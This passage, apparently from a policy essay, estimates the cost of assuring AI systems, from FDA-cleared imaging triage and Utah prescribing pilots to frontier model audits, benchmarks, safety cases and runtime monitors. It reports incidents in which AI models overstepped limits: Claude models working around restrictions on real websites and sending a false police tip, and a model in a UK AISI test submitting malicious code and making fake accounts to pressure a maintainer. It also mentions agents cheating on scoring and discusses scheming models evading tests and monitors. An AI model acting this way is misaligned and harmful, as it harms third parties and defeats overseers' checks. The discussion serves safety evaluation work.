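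Testing grew with the number of findings. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026) reproduces the FDA's letter and Aidoc's summary of its study. Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, and three senior radiologists supplied the correct answers. For each finding, the software had to achieve an AUC above 0.95, which means scoring a randomly chosen scan with the condition higher than one without it more than 95% of the time. The AUCs ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.00 for spleen injury.

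Using a separate set of scans for each of the 11 findings would have required 3,080 scans. Aidoc used only 1,769 different scans, 43% fewer, so it must have used many of them for more than one finding. For example, a scan of a patient with appendicitis can also test whether the software wrongly reports a damaged spleen. The 11 findings needed about six times as many scans as one finding. This is a small example of how a broader system can reuse the same evidence across its uses.

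The saving may shrink as the list of conditions grows. Companies can easily find scans of common conditions. For a rare condition, scans without it cost nothing extra, but companies may have to search the archives of many hospitals to find enough scans that show it.

Testing findings separately can also hide a high rate of false alarms across the whole product. Aidoc's software exceeded 80% specificity on every finding, meaning that it correctly raised no alarm on more than 80% of scans without the condition. If each of the 11 detectors had only just reached 80% and their errors were independent, 91% of scans with none of the conditions would set off at least one false alarm. At 99% specificity, about 10% would. The high AUCs suggest that Aidoc's software does much better than the 80% case, but a product with 50 findings could meet a pass mark that would be tolerable for one finding and still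 raise too many false alarms to be useful.

The study also supports a weaker claim than the earlier testing examples do. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect record on 280 scans would show only that the software errs less than about once in 93 scans. The FDA can accept this because a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way. The software changes the order in which scans are read and makes no diagnosis. The radiologist's attention, like that of the driver in a Level 2 car, reduces what the maker has to prove.

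Aidoc did not publish what the study cost, but if each of the three radiologists spent ten minutes on each scan at $300 an hour, the readings would cost about $265,000. The full cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out engineers, documentation and access to the scans. In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, the main trial of a high-risk device costs $30.7 million, because it follows 565 patients at about $54,000 each. Software that can be tested on stored scans avoids most of that expense.

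Clearance applies to the finished product and its 11 listed uses, so Aidoc cannot sell the underlying model for every condition it might recognise. Other developers are also extending their products one list of uses at a time. In September 2026, the FDA cleared a2z-Abdo-Triage for ten findings on abdominal scans (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Two months later, it cleared a2z-Omni-Triage for nine findings (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Also in September, it cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

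### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA generally requires a new application when a device changes significantly after it goes on sale. This suits hip implants, which change little, better than software that its developer regularly retrains. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received Aidoc's application on 17 September 2025 and cleared it on 7 January 2026, 112 days later. If every retrained version took that long, a company that retrained its model every three months would submit each new version before the FDA had cleared the last one.

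A company can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, in which it lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the developer of a lesion detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release each version only if it finds at least 95% of the lesions in a reserved test set. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

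The plan saves fees and waiting time, but the company still has to run the tests and know in advance what it will change. The FDA also expects the changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for triage software could cover better detection of the existing 11 conditions but probably not the addition of a twelfth. Aidoc's January clearance did not include such a plan.

Planning is harder when another company controls the model and can update it. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, whatever the supplier had done.

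The FDA also suggested that a model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the agency, and device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would spread part of the fixed cost F in the earlier cost function over many products, though each maker would still have to pay for evidence about its own use of the model.

The discussion paper grades risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. These scales cover the software's range of actions and criticality, but not its number of tasks. Software that answers 1,000 kinds of question could get the same grade as software that answers one, if their worst errors were equally harmful. The FDA asks whether makers of agents should evaluate them further, but it proposes no separate rules for agents.

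It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would delay some of the cost, and patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime. The paper is not formal guidance, and Covington thinks a settled policy could take months or years.

### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

Utah is already trying a version of that exchange. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

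| Patients | What a doctor does | Largest error rate consistent with a clean record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the 3/p rule and assumes that the doctor notices every error, though some would escape notice, such as when a patient leaves out an allergy. Five hundred clean cases would be weak evidence for a drug that could kill someone, but most mistakes with these treatments would mean irritated skin or acne that fails to clear. The pilot can rely on little evidence because its scope and criticality are both low.

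Review by doctors is expensive relative to Nolla's prices, which start at $4.99 a month. If a doctor earns $200 an hour and spends three minutes on a case, each check costs $10, or about two months of the cheapest subscription. Checking all of the first 500 cases would cost only about $5,000, but checking every case for as long as the service ran could use up most of its income. This gives the company a strong reason to want to reach the later stages, when review is lighter.

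The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal, and any change to the proposal needs a written amendment that all parties sign. Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. The agreement also says that Utah is not endorsing or approving the technology.

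An older pilot in Utah has a much wider scope. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. It covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A renewal is simpler than a first prescription because a clinician has already chosen the drug, but a wrong decision about a heart or diabetes drug can do far more harm than one about an acne cream.

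Accounts of its safeguards differ in how much review they describe, which affects cost. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone in that class, and then sample about 10%. Stanford Health Policy describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000, without mentioning drug classes.

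If the requirement applies to each class, the work grows with the system's scope. With 20 classes, doctors would check 5,000 renewals. If they found no errors, that would support a claim that the error rate in each class is below about 1.2%. If the requirement applies to the pilot as a whole, doctors would check only 250 renewals, an average of little more than one per drug. Finding no errors would support the same 1.2% limit for the overall mix of renewals, but almost no claim about any particular drug.

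Doctors on the state's medical licensing board were not satisfied with the safeguards. In an April 2026 letter, the board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

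## What does it cost to assure a general-purpose model or agent today?

The most capable general-purpose systems, which researchers call frontier AI, can answer questions about any of the drugs that Doctronic's system renews, and they can also write software, draft contracts and operate computers. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that an outside audit of such a system might cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is less than the FDA charges to review a single high-risk medical device.

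An auditor working at that price accepts most of what the developer says without checking it. The developer also makes a different kind of claim than a device maker does.

### What the developer argues

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a frontier model in which the developer has to show that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million per year. They meant it only as an illustration and don't claim such a case would be sound. Testing could never support the target directly, because by the 3/p rule the developer would have to run the model for about 30 million years without such an event.

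Instead, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Experts work out which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Testers then try to get the model to show those abilities, and the developer argues that it falls well short of them.

This "inability argument" suits a general system because it covers every use at once. If a model can't write working attack code, it can't do so for any user. But testers may have failed to bring out an ability that the model has. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a safety margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

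The argument no longer works when a model has dangerous abilities. The developer then has to show that safeguards prevent a catastrophe, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause one. Testing a safeguard means trying to defeat it as an attacker would. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs that it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. Detection depended on the two models' relative strength, so a developer who upgrades either model would have to measure detection again.

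Gathering evidence about a model's own conduct requires a lot of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models and the raw text they write while reasoning.

Outside reviewers also check the written argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. For this one type of risk, METR's evidence included a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

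### Who assures each use

In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the conditions under which the safety case holds include how the developer trained the model, who can use it (anyone with a free account) and how staff learn of suspected misuse, but not a list of tasks. Buhl and colleagues say a frontier safety case can cover more than one use, and they expect many to cover open-ended use by large numbers of people. Khlaaf instead wanted a separate operating domain for each application.

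*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) attributes the difference to where each group of engineers looks for danger. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", on a system in a particular setting, with its roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier developers mostly work "upstream", on dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make a bomb.

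A hospital that builds a dosing assistant on a frontier model gets little help from the upstream argument, because evidence that the model won't assist a terrorist doesn't show that it will reduce a dose for a patient with failing kidneys. In the earlier cost function, producing the upstream argument is part of the fixed cost F, and producing the hospital's evidence is c, the cost for one context. A developer can pay F once and then sell the model for thousands of uses. Nobody pays c for most of those uses, and many don't require it because a bad answer would do no harm.

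Where a bad answer could hurt someone, c may be very high. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) gives examples of general models in safety-critical settings, including clinical assistants that talk with patients or staff and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. Safety engineers' methods assume a bounded context, and the way developers build these models can be too complex for those methods. A deployer using a closed model also can't inspect the training data or the weights, so it has to get evidence from outside or persuade the supplier to share some.

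### The price of an outside audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They stress that their prices are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
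| 2, moderate | Months | Mostly direct evidence from the areas they sample | Problems in other areas, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full information about the company's activities | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

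When the paper was written in January 2026, nobody had gone beyond level 1. Its authors called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, so the prices for those two levels are guesses about services that nobody could yet buy. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they should know what evaluations cost, but they also want companies to commission more of them.

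These are small sums for a frontier developer, whose training runs can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If training costs $300 million, the most expensive level 1 audit adds 0.2%, and a $5 million audit adds 1.7%. By comparison, in Sertkaya and colleagues' model, FDA submission and review made up 3% of spending on a high-risk device.

An audit fee covers only independent review, one of the costs listed earlier. It excludes the developer's own tests, safety staff salaries, safeguards, monitoring after release, and the cost of any delay. The FDA's fee also covers only review, but Sertkaya and colleagues could at least roughly estimate the cost of the clinical trial behind the application.

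An audit's conclusions may also stay valid for only days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A company that released a model every two months and bought a new level 1 audit each time would spend $1.8–3.6 million a year. For the same money, it could have something close to continuous auditing. Brundage and colleagues think that automation could lower prices, but that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise.

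### What it costs to run the tests

Researchers publish the cost of running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one agent once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, costs several hundred dollars, and that a development cycle may need dozens of runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that one run costs thousands of dollars for some models. The price of a given level of performance has been falling, but the total cost of benchmarking has risen, and academic groups struggle to pay it.

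Longer and more realistic tests cost more per attempt. Running all of *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents try to do real AI research, can cost more than $300 in model fees and another $360 in graphics processor time. *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to test how well agents adapt. A run costs about $50 on one of the cheaper models and $150 on another. For frontier models, the researchers used subscriptions at roughly $220 a month, and they thought the same runs might have cost around ten times as much at standard prices.

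These totals are tiny compared with an aviation budget, but the tests are also small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts each task five times. If an agent passed all 89 tasks, the 3/p rule would support a failure rate below about 3.4%. The repeated attempts add less evidence than their number suggests, because five tries at one task are weak evidence about performance on a different task.

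Published costs per attempt allow a better estimate than the invented $50 per trial used earlier. *Video2World* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build interactive simulations from videos. Running nine agents on 222 tasks cost about $9,700 in model fees, an average of $4.85 per attempt. The two most expensive models cost about $14 per attempt. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests whether AI systems that serve several people keep each person's information from the wrong users, cost much less per attempt.

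| Type of trial | Cost per trial | Cost of 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| *PiSAs*, one agent | $0.08 | $2,500 |
| *PiSAs*, several agents and a coordinator | $0.41 | $12,000 |
| *Video2World*, average | $4.85 | $146,000 |
| *Video2World*, most expensive models | $14 | $420,000 |
| Earlier invented example | $50 | $1.5 million |

That many clean trials would support the earlier one-in-10,000 claim about the agent's average, and a frontier developer could easily afford them even at $14 each. Separate claims for 200 task types would cost $29–84 million at *Video2World* prices, which is expensive but well within the means of a company that spends hundreds of millions on training.

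Where a program can grade the result, the main obstacle is the failure rate rather than money. Agents fail ordinary tasks far too often to complete 30,000 trials without a failure. A safety claim would count only dangerous failures, which are presumably much rarer, but somebody has to decide which failures were dangerous. If a lawyer or an engineer spends an hour reviewing each trial at $150 an hour, the review adds $4.5 million to the cost of the 30,000 trials.

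*PiSAs* also isolates one reason why agents are expensive to test. It ran three designs through the same scenarios. A single agent cost $182 in total, a group of agents that talked directly to each other cost $492, and a group with a central coordinator cost $876, almost five times the single agent's cost. The extra money went on messages between agents, calls to the coordinator, and longer records for the AI judges to read.

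### When a task takes a person 27 hours

METR measures how capable agents are by comparing them with people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, which it calls the agent's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

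The human side of that comparison is expensive. If testers pay people $100 an hour and have three of them attempt each of 100 tasks, one-hour tasks cost $30,000 in total and 27-hour tasks cost $810,000, more than a level 1 audit. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. If testers lengthened their tasks at the same rate, the cost of human comparisons would also rise tenfold a year.

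Evaluators can economise by timing fewer people or by estimating how long tasks take humans. METR relied on estimates for some tasks that no human had completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examined how such gaps in the human data affect the results. Accounting for the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is much more reliable than any single time horizon estimate.

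Running the agents also takes work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for its earlier set of tasks. Staff set up the model with suitable tools, practise on a small set of tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs, six per task. The runs should take a day, but in practice something breaks, or an agent cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and several people have to check the suspicious runs, so the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours couldn't be measured reliably with those tasks, so it had to pay for harder tasks as models improved.

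A 27-hour time horizon is also little evidence of safety, because it is the task length at which the agent fails half the time. METR explains that measuring the length at which agents succeed 99% of the time would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. An airline would want to know about failure rates thousands of times lower than 1%.

Grading is hardest where a good answer is a matter of judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The researchers found none of the designs useful, although METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Testers can't automate this kind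 of grading just by writing a program, so it takes up the time of the same specialists who build the tests.

### Tests that reach the real world

The most informative test of an agent puts it in the conditions it will face after release, with real websites and real people. A test like this can harm people, including the owners of those websites.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police said that taking two months to detect and report it was unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact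 as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Developers who cut off an agent's internet access during testing have to build and maintain copies of the websites, mail servers and payment systems it would use. This adds to the cost of testing, and the results can be weaker evidence because the copies are rarely perfect and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in one. Developers could instead keep the live connection and have people watch every run, but they would then have to pay for hours of staff time per trial.

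The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards were off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

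It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although its answers often described attacking as harmful when researchers asked it separately. Asking a model what it would do costs a few cents, but in this case the answers predicted its behavior poorly, so researchers needed the expensive kind of test to find out what it would do.

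### Assessors who stay

Three-week audits don't suit systems that change every month, so developers have started to keep outside assessors on hand. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. METR has six people there, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope.

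This turns outside review from an occasional fee into a running cost. If each of the six team members costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), the METR team costs $1.8 million a year, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spend answering questions. That cost hardly changes with the number of models, so if Anthropic released 12 models or major updates in a year, the team would cost $150,000 for each, half the price of the cheapest level 1 audit. The team would also start each assessment already knowing how the company works.

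Someone other than the developer may have to pay for the evaluation team. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to fund level 3 audits. Donors or governments would then pay part of the assurance cost, and that part wouldn't appear in the developer's accounts.

Close access gives assessors more confidence than it gives everyone else. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and described what it could of the missing evidence in a table. An aviation regulator's records are also largely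 confidential, but the regulator can ground aircraft, while METR can only publish its views and leave readers to decide how far to trust it.

### Is assurance cheap for general models?

On price alone, more general systems seem cheaper to assure. A level 2 audit of a model that millions of people use for all kinds of tasks might cost $1 million, while a car maker may spend $1.5 billion developing a system that drives on motorways. Even if only a tenth of that goes on assurance, the car maker spends $150 million, or 150 times the cost of the audit.

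But the conclusions aren't comparable. In examples from Brundage and colleagues, a level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. Neither is a claim about how often the system will hurt someone. The motorway system's maker, by contrast, has to argue that the car is safe across its whole operating domain with nobody watching the road.

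*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a more basic objection from safety engineering, arguing that frontier safety cases have borrowed the name of an established method but left out much of its substance. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system leaves service, whereas frontier developers mostly build the model first and then justify releasing it. The paper points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that surviving its test flights is only part of the argument.

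They also object to the reasoning in some of the arguments. One published template concludes from test evidence that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. A document like that can become "paper safety", which confirms what its authors already believed. The Nimrod review found the same danger in a conventional, non-AI safety case.

Meeting this criticism would cost developers money beyond audit fees. A developer might change the training data so that the model learns less about making biological or chemical weapons, or reject a design that performs better but whose reasoning is hidden. The result would be a more expensive training run or a less capable product, and nobody would label either one a cost of assurance.

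The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Feakins and colleagues see significant rigour in how frontier researchers evaluate models, and think the tests could form an important part of a proper safety case. Buhl and colleagues had already briefly discussed assurance throughout a system's life, and they say a developer must justify its safety policy as well as follow it. Buhl and colleagues can also fairly say that the field is new. Britain's nuclear engineers knew what each reactor would be used for, whereas a frontier developer starts without knowing what people will do with the model, as the BIG argument recognises.

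Greenblatt, an alignment researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases worsens how people reason about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

Sceptics also doubt that companies would have time to make a strong case if they built systems better than human experts within a few years. A company would have to show that even the best-resourced state hackers couldn't steal the model, and that the model wasn't scheming (hiding its real goals and behaving well to avoid correction).

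An example with invented numbers shows why the second task is so hard. Suppose the evidence so far leaves a 4% chance that a model is scheming, and the developer wants to reduce it to 0.2%. The odds must fall from 1:24 to 1:499, so the developer needs new evidence that is about 21 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a scheming one. But a scheming model would be trying to pass the tests. If an honest model is only twice as likely as a scheming one to produce a clean result, the developer needs five independent clean results. Running the same kind of test five times wouldn't provide them, since a scheming model that passes it once can probably pass it again.

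If the evidence would take several years to gather, a company has to wait or go ahead without it. The sceptics expect companies to go ahead, because rivals wouldn't wait for them. On that view, the price of a strong safety case hardly affects what a company spends, because the company would never pay for one.

One reply is to accept a higher limit on risk, since showing that the chance of catastrophe is below 5% takes much less evidence than showing that it is below 0.2%. Many people would find a 5% chance unacceptable, though. Another reply is that writing a safety case is useful even when the case fails. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure much more dangerous systems reliably, but they think writing out the argument helps reviewers find its weak steps. That benefit depends on the company acting on what the reviewers find.

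More money might eventually support stronger claims. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 audits could become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Even then, they say, people wouldn't rely on a level 3 audit where the stakes were very high if they believed the company would take any chance to cut corners or deceive its auditors.

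## How can the same confidence be bought for less?

A developer who can't afford the usual evidence for a strong safety claim can sometimes support the same claim with less evidence, or produce that evidence more cheaply. Most methods for doing this save more on a narrow system than on a general one.

### Keeping the critical part small

One long-standing method, called partitioning, is to put the functions that prevent harm into a small, simple part of the system and stop everything else from interfering with it. Suppose an aircraft computer runs 100,000 lines of code, of which 10,000 move the flaps and the rest keep maintenance records. If the two share memory freely, a bug in the record-keeping code could move the flaps, so the developer has to treat all 100,000 lines as level A. At the slow end of the Rockwell Collins ranges, that takes about 33,000 person-days. With a reliable barrier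 between them, the flap code takes 3,300 person-days at level A and the record-keeping code takes 3,600 at level D, for a total of about a fifth of the original effort.

The barrier needs assurance too. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby rank such mechanisms among the hardest engineering problems in computer science and advise developers to use proven products instead of building their own.

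A car maker can also split one strict requirement between two components. Under ISO 26262, a grade D requirement not to hit the vehicle ahead can become two grade B requirements, one for a camera system and one for a radar system, because the car crashes only if both fail. Engineers call this ASIL decomposition, after the standard's grades (automotive safety integrity levels). The maker can develop each component less rigorously, but still has to test the combination to grade D and show that a single cause is unlikely to disable both.

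If each of two components fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 100 million. But if 1% of each component's failures have a shared cause, such as heavy spray from a lorry, both fail together about once in a million, or 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent, nor any strong reason to believe it, since some situations are hard to interpret with any sensor.

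### A simple monitor around a complex function

Partitioning doesn't help when the complex part does the dangerous work, as when a neural network drives a car. Engineers can instead monitor that part and switch to a simpler one when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for drones, endorses the same approach. A neural network can fly a drone while conventional navigation software watches the drone's position and steers it back if it is about to leave its permitted airspace. The claim that the drone will stay in its airspace then depends on the navigation software, so the developer needs little evidence about the network.

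The motorway driving system shows how a monitor changes where the testing money is spent. The target is still fewer than one serious crash in 100 million miles, but a monitor replaces the watching driver. The table applies the 3/p rule separately to the learned driving system and the monitor, using invented prices of $2 per test mile and $2,000 per staged dangerous situation.

| Dangerous errors the monitor misses | Clean miles for the learned system | Situations the monitor must handle without a miss | Total cost |
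|---|---|---|---|
| All (no monitor) | 300 million | None | $600 million |
| 1 in 10 | 30 million | 30 | $60 million |
| 1 in 100 | 3 million | 300 | $6.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | $6.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | $60 million |

Even a mediocre monitor saves most of the money. In the last row, almost all the spending has moved to the monitor, and the total has gone back up. The staged situations also have to resemble the errors the learned system makes, which the maker may not know in advance.

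A simple monitor also needs less testing, because engineers can understand its design. Without that understanding, a test with no failures gives only even odds that the system will run for equally long again without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident, from analysing the design, that the program has no faults, the same test supports a prediction about ten times as long. A maker can also start with a small fleet and predict only its first year. If the prediction has to cover 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing is enough given that prior confidence, and the first year's record then helps to support the prediction for the second. Engineers don't understand a large neural network well enough to have that kind of confidence before testing.

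But the monitor needs the positions of the other vehicles, and if it gets them from the learned system, it will miss whatever the learned system misses. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian its sensors had first detected 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, so any monitor that relied on the same software would have used the same wrong predictions.

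A monitor with its own radar and conventional software avoids this, but it brakes late and hard, which is itself a hazard on a motorway. It also covers only some kinds of accident. A study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. A more sophisticated monitor would need learned perception, so the maker would have to assure a second network.

One suggested compromise has three layers. A learned system drives, a second learned system watches for danger and intervenes gently, and a conventional backup brakes hard if both fail. The maker only has to show that the middle layer keeps emergency braking tolerably rare, which takes much weaker evidence than showing that it prevents every crash. The maker could also fit different backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic jams, and cameras with a reduction in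 speed on the open motorway. Each backup stays simple because it only has to handle a narrow range of conditions.

For most of a general agent's tasks, nobody can write the rule that the monitor should enforce. A short program can check a drone's position against the coordinates of its permitted airspace, but no short program can determine whether an email will offend a client or whether a contract leaves out something important. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model asked to rewrite some text. A monitor may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker who wants better English from a student who is plagiarising. A monitor that could make such distinctions would probably be another language model, which is just as hard to assure.

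Simple rules can cover some of an agent's actions, such as a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or a ban on deleting files outside one folder. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested such rules in a sandbox, where each proposed action had to meet formal conditions before it could run. The checker blocked 12 of 18 planted unsafe actions, while a plain list of forbidden commands blocked five. It also let through all six destructive actions that the agent was allowed to take. With so few attempts, the true share of unsafe actions that it blocks could be from about 40% to 87%. A monitor that misses a third of dangerous errors reduces the testing that the underlying system needs by only two thirds, whereas the best monitors in the motorway example reduce it a hundredfold or more.

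### Reusing evidence from a supplier

ISO 26262 lets a supplier assure a part before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions about how the part will be used, such as a maximum speed, and builds a safety argument on them. Each car maker then checks that the assumptions hold in its own car and doesn't have to repeat the supplier's work. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

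McDermid and colleagues report that this is harder than it sounds. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a car maker might fit at all four wheels, at the two rear wheels only, or at each front wheel with a single motor on the rear axle. Depending on the layout, a sudden loss of power may pull the car to one side or merely slow it down. The supplier had to consider every layout, which was more complex than analysing one actual design.

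Unlike a motor, which has a handful of possible layouts, a general model has an unlimited number of possible uses. Its developer can't write down assumptions for all of them, so it can supply only evidence that applies widely. The table shows what evidence a company that builds the hospital dosing assistant from the previous section might still need to supply.

| What the model's developer might supply | What the assistant's builder still has to prove |
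|---|---|
| Tests showing that the model won't help someone make a weapon | Which dosing errors could harm a patient, and that the list is complete enough |
| Scores on medical exam questions | How often the assistant gets doses wrong for this hospital's patients, drugs and records |
| Tests of whether users can talk the model out of its safeguards | That text in a patient's record can't change the dose |
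| A version number and notice of updates | That the evidence still holds after each update |
| Nothing | That a pharmacist or a fixed dose limit catches the remaining errors |

The builder's column contains most of the work that protects the patient. The left column also lacks a hazard analysis. McDermid and colleagues point out that the capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety framework, such as the ability to automate cyberattacks, aren't hazards in the safety engineer's sense, because nobody can judge a capability's benefit or risk without knowing the application.

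The builder has one advantage over the model's developer. A dosing assistant never needs to answer questions about chemical weapons or hacking, so the builder can block everything except dosing questions. Blocking them makes the system less general and cheaply removes whole classes of risk.

Products that share evidence about a model also share the model's faults. If the hospital buys one product to propose doses and another to check them, and both run on the same model, they may make the same mistake about the same patient. A fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of products at once. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a general-purpose model should perhaps have stronger assurance than any single application, because it faces more demands than any of them, although assuring it seems harder. Developers would then spend some of what they save through economies of scope on assuring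 the model.

### Spending where the stakes are

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines an alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra money, developer time and computing needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, along with any performance lost. People often assume that competition will keep companies from accepting a large tax, because those that do will lose customers to those that don't.

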